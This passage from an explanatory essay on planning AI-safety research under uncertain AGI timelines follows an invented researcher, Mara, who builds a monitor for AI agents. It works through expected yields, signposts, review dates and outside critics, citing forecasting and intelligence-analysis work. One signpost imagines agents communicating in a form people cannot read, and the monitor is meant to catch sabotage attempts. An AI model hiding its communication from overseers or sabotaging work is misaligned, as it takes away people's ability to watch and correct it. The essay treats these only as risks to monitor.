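| 10 | 22% | 12 |
| 20 | 12.5% | 6 |
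| 30 | 0% | 0 |

In the last row, neither answer would change the decision.

Researchers can sometimes raise a project's salvage value by accepting a lower yield if its premise is true. Suppose Mara's monitor would yield 100 if AGI came early and 10 if it came late. Making it work with more kinds of model would raise the late yield to 30, but the extra work would lower the early yield to 90. She would lose 10 if P is true and gain 20 if it is false, so the change is worthwhile if P is less than two-thirds likely. If the probability of P is 0.4, the change raises her expected yield from 46 to 54.

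The guarantee holds only if the alternative is worth no more than 30 when P is false. Suppose Jonas's theory would yield 10 if AGI came early and 80 if it came late. A monitor worth 100 in the early case and 30 in the late case is then the better choice only if early AGI is more than about 36% likely, so the choice again depends on when AGI is likely to come. The 30 is also an estimate, usually made by someone who wants the project to continue. Mara can partly check this estimate now by testing her monitor on a model it was not designed for.

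### A register for Mara's project

Mara can put these ideas together in a one-page register. In this invented example, each probability assumes that the premises to its left hold.

| | AGI arrives by the end of 2029 | The first AGI resembles today's models | Staff act on the monitor's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Signpost | At the end of 2027, outside evaluators find that AI has less than tripled the pace of research at leading companies | A leading company uses agents that communicate in a form people cannot read | Staff dismiss more than half of the planted alarms in a drill |
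| Review date | 31 January 2028 | 1 June 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Salvage value | 30% | 10%: the collection of sabotage attempts | 40%: the monitor can pause an agent by itself |
| Outside critic | Jonas | An engineer working on a different kind of model | A bank's head of security |
| If the signpost appears | Move to Jonas's project | Rewrite the monitor to read actions instead of messages | Make pausing automatic |

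The 50% is the average of five people's estimates, which they wrote down before talking to each other. Mandel and Tetlock recommend averaging because individual errors partly cancel. Together, the three probabilities give a 24% chance that everything goes as planned.

Each signpost names something that an outsider could check. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) suggests adding forecasters' probabilities and carefully worded questions to intelligence analysts' existing techniques. Mara can do this with the first signpost. She thinks there is a 20% chance of seeing it if AGI is coming by the end of 2029, and a 60% chance if it isn't. She starts with a 50% probability of AGI by then, so the signpost has a 40% chance of appearing overall. Her probability for early AGI falls to 25% (0.1 / 0.4) if it appears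 and rises to about 67% (0.4 / 0.6) if it doesn't.

Those results fall on either side of the 36% at which Jonas's project becomes the better choice, so the signpost can change her decision. Staying with the monitor whatever happens has an expected yield of 65 units, and switching if the signpost appears raises it to 71. For simplicity, these figures assume she could still get the full yield of either project in 2028. The signpost is worth less the later she can switch.

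If the company refuses to let evaluators in, Mara should still hold the review and not count the missing evaluation as support for her premise. Jonas should help set the threshold now, while neither of them knows whom it will favour. He also needs access to her results and methods. DeepMind's paper similarly recommends that the teams attacking its safeguards be separate from the people who built them, and says these teams may be given full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

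### What the register costs

If Mara spends one day a quarter on the register, that takes four of her roughly 220 working days a year, or just under 2%. By these figures, the time is well spent, because the first signpost alone raises her expected yield by 9%. If her only alternative were the safe project worth 30, that signpost would add nothing, and she could leave it out.

A false alarm can make a researcher abandon valuable work. In a quarter of the cases where the first signpost appears, AGI is still coming early, and Mara has given up 100 units for 10. She accepts this risk because she gains 50 units in each of the other cases. More signposts mean more false alarms. If each of her three has a 20% chance of appearing even when its premise is true, and they are independent, there is a 49% chance of at least one false alarm. When a signpost appears, researchers should therefore usually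 review the project before deciding to end it, unless waiting would be dangerous.

Reviews can also become a formality. Many of the analysts Artner and colleagues interviewed thought structured techniques took too long, and the reviewers warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if people treat them as boxes to tick. But lack of time may not be the real obstacle. In the dissertation's survey of 80 analysts, one in three never used the techniques, and time pressure made no significant difference to who used them. Analysts who had been trained in the techniques and thought them valuable were more likely to use them.

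Mara is more likely to take a review seriously if it has changed a project before, or clearly could. Before each review, she and her critic can write down which answer would change what she does. If they can't think of one, they should change the question or cancel the review.
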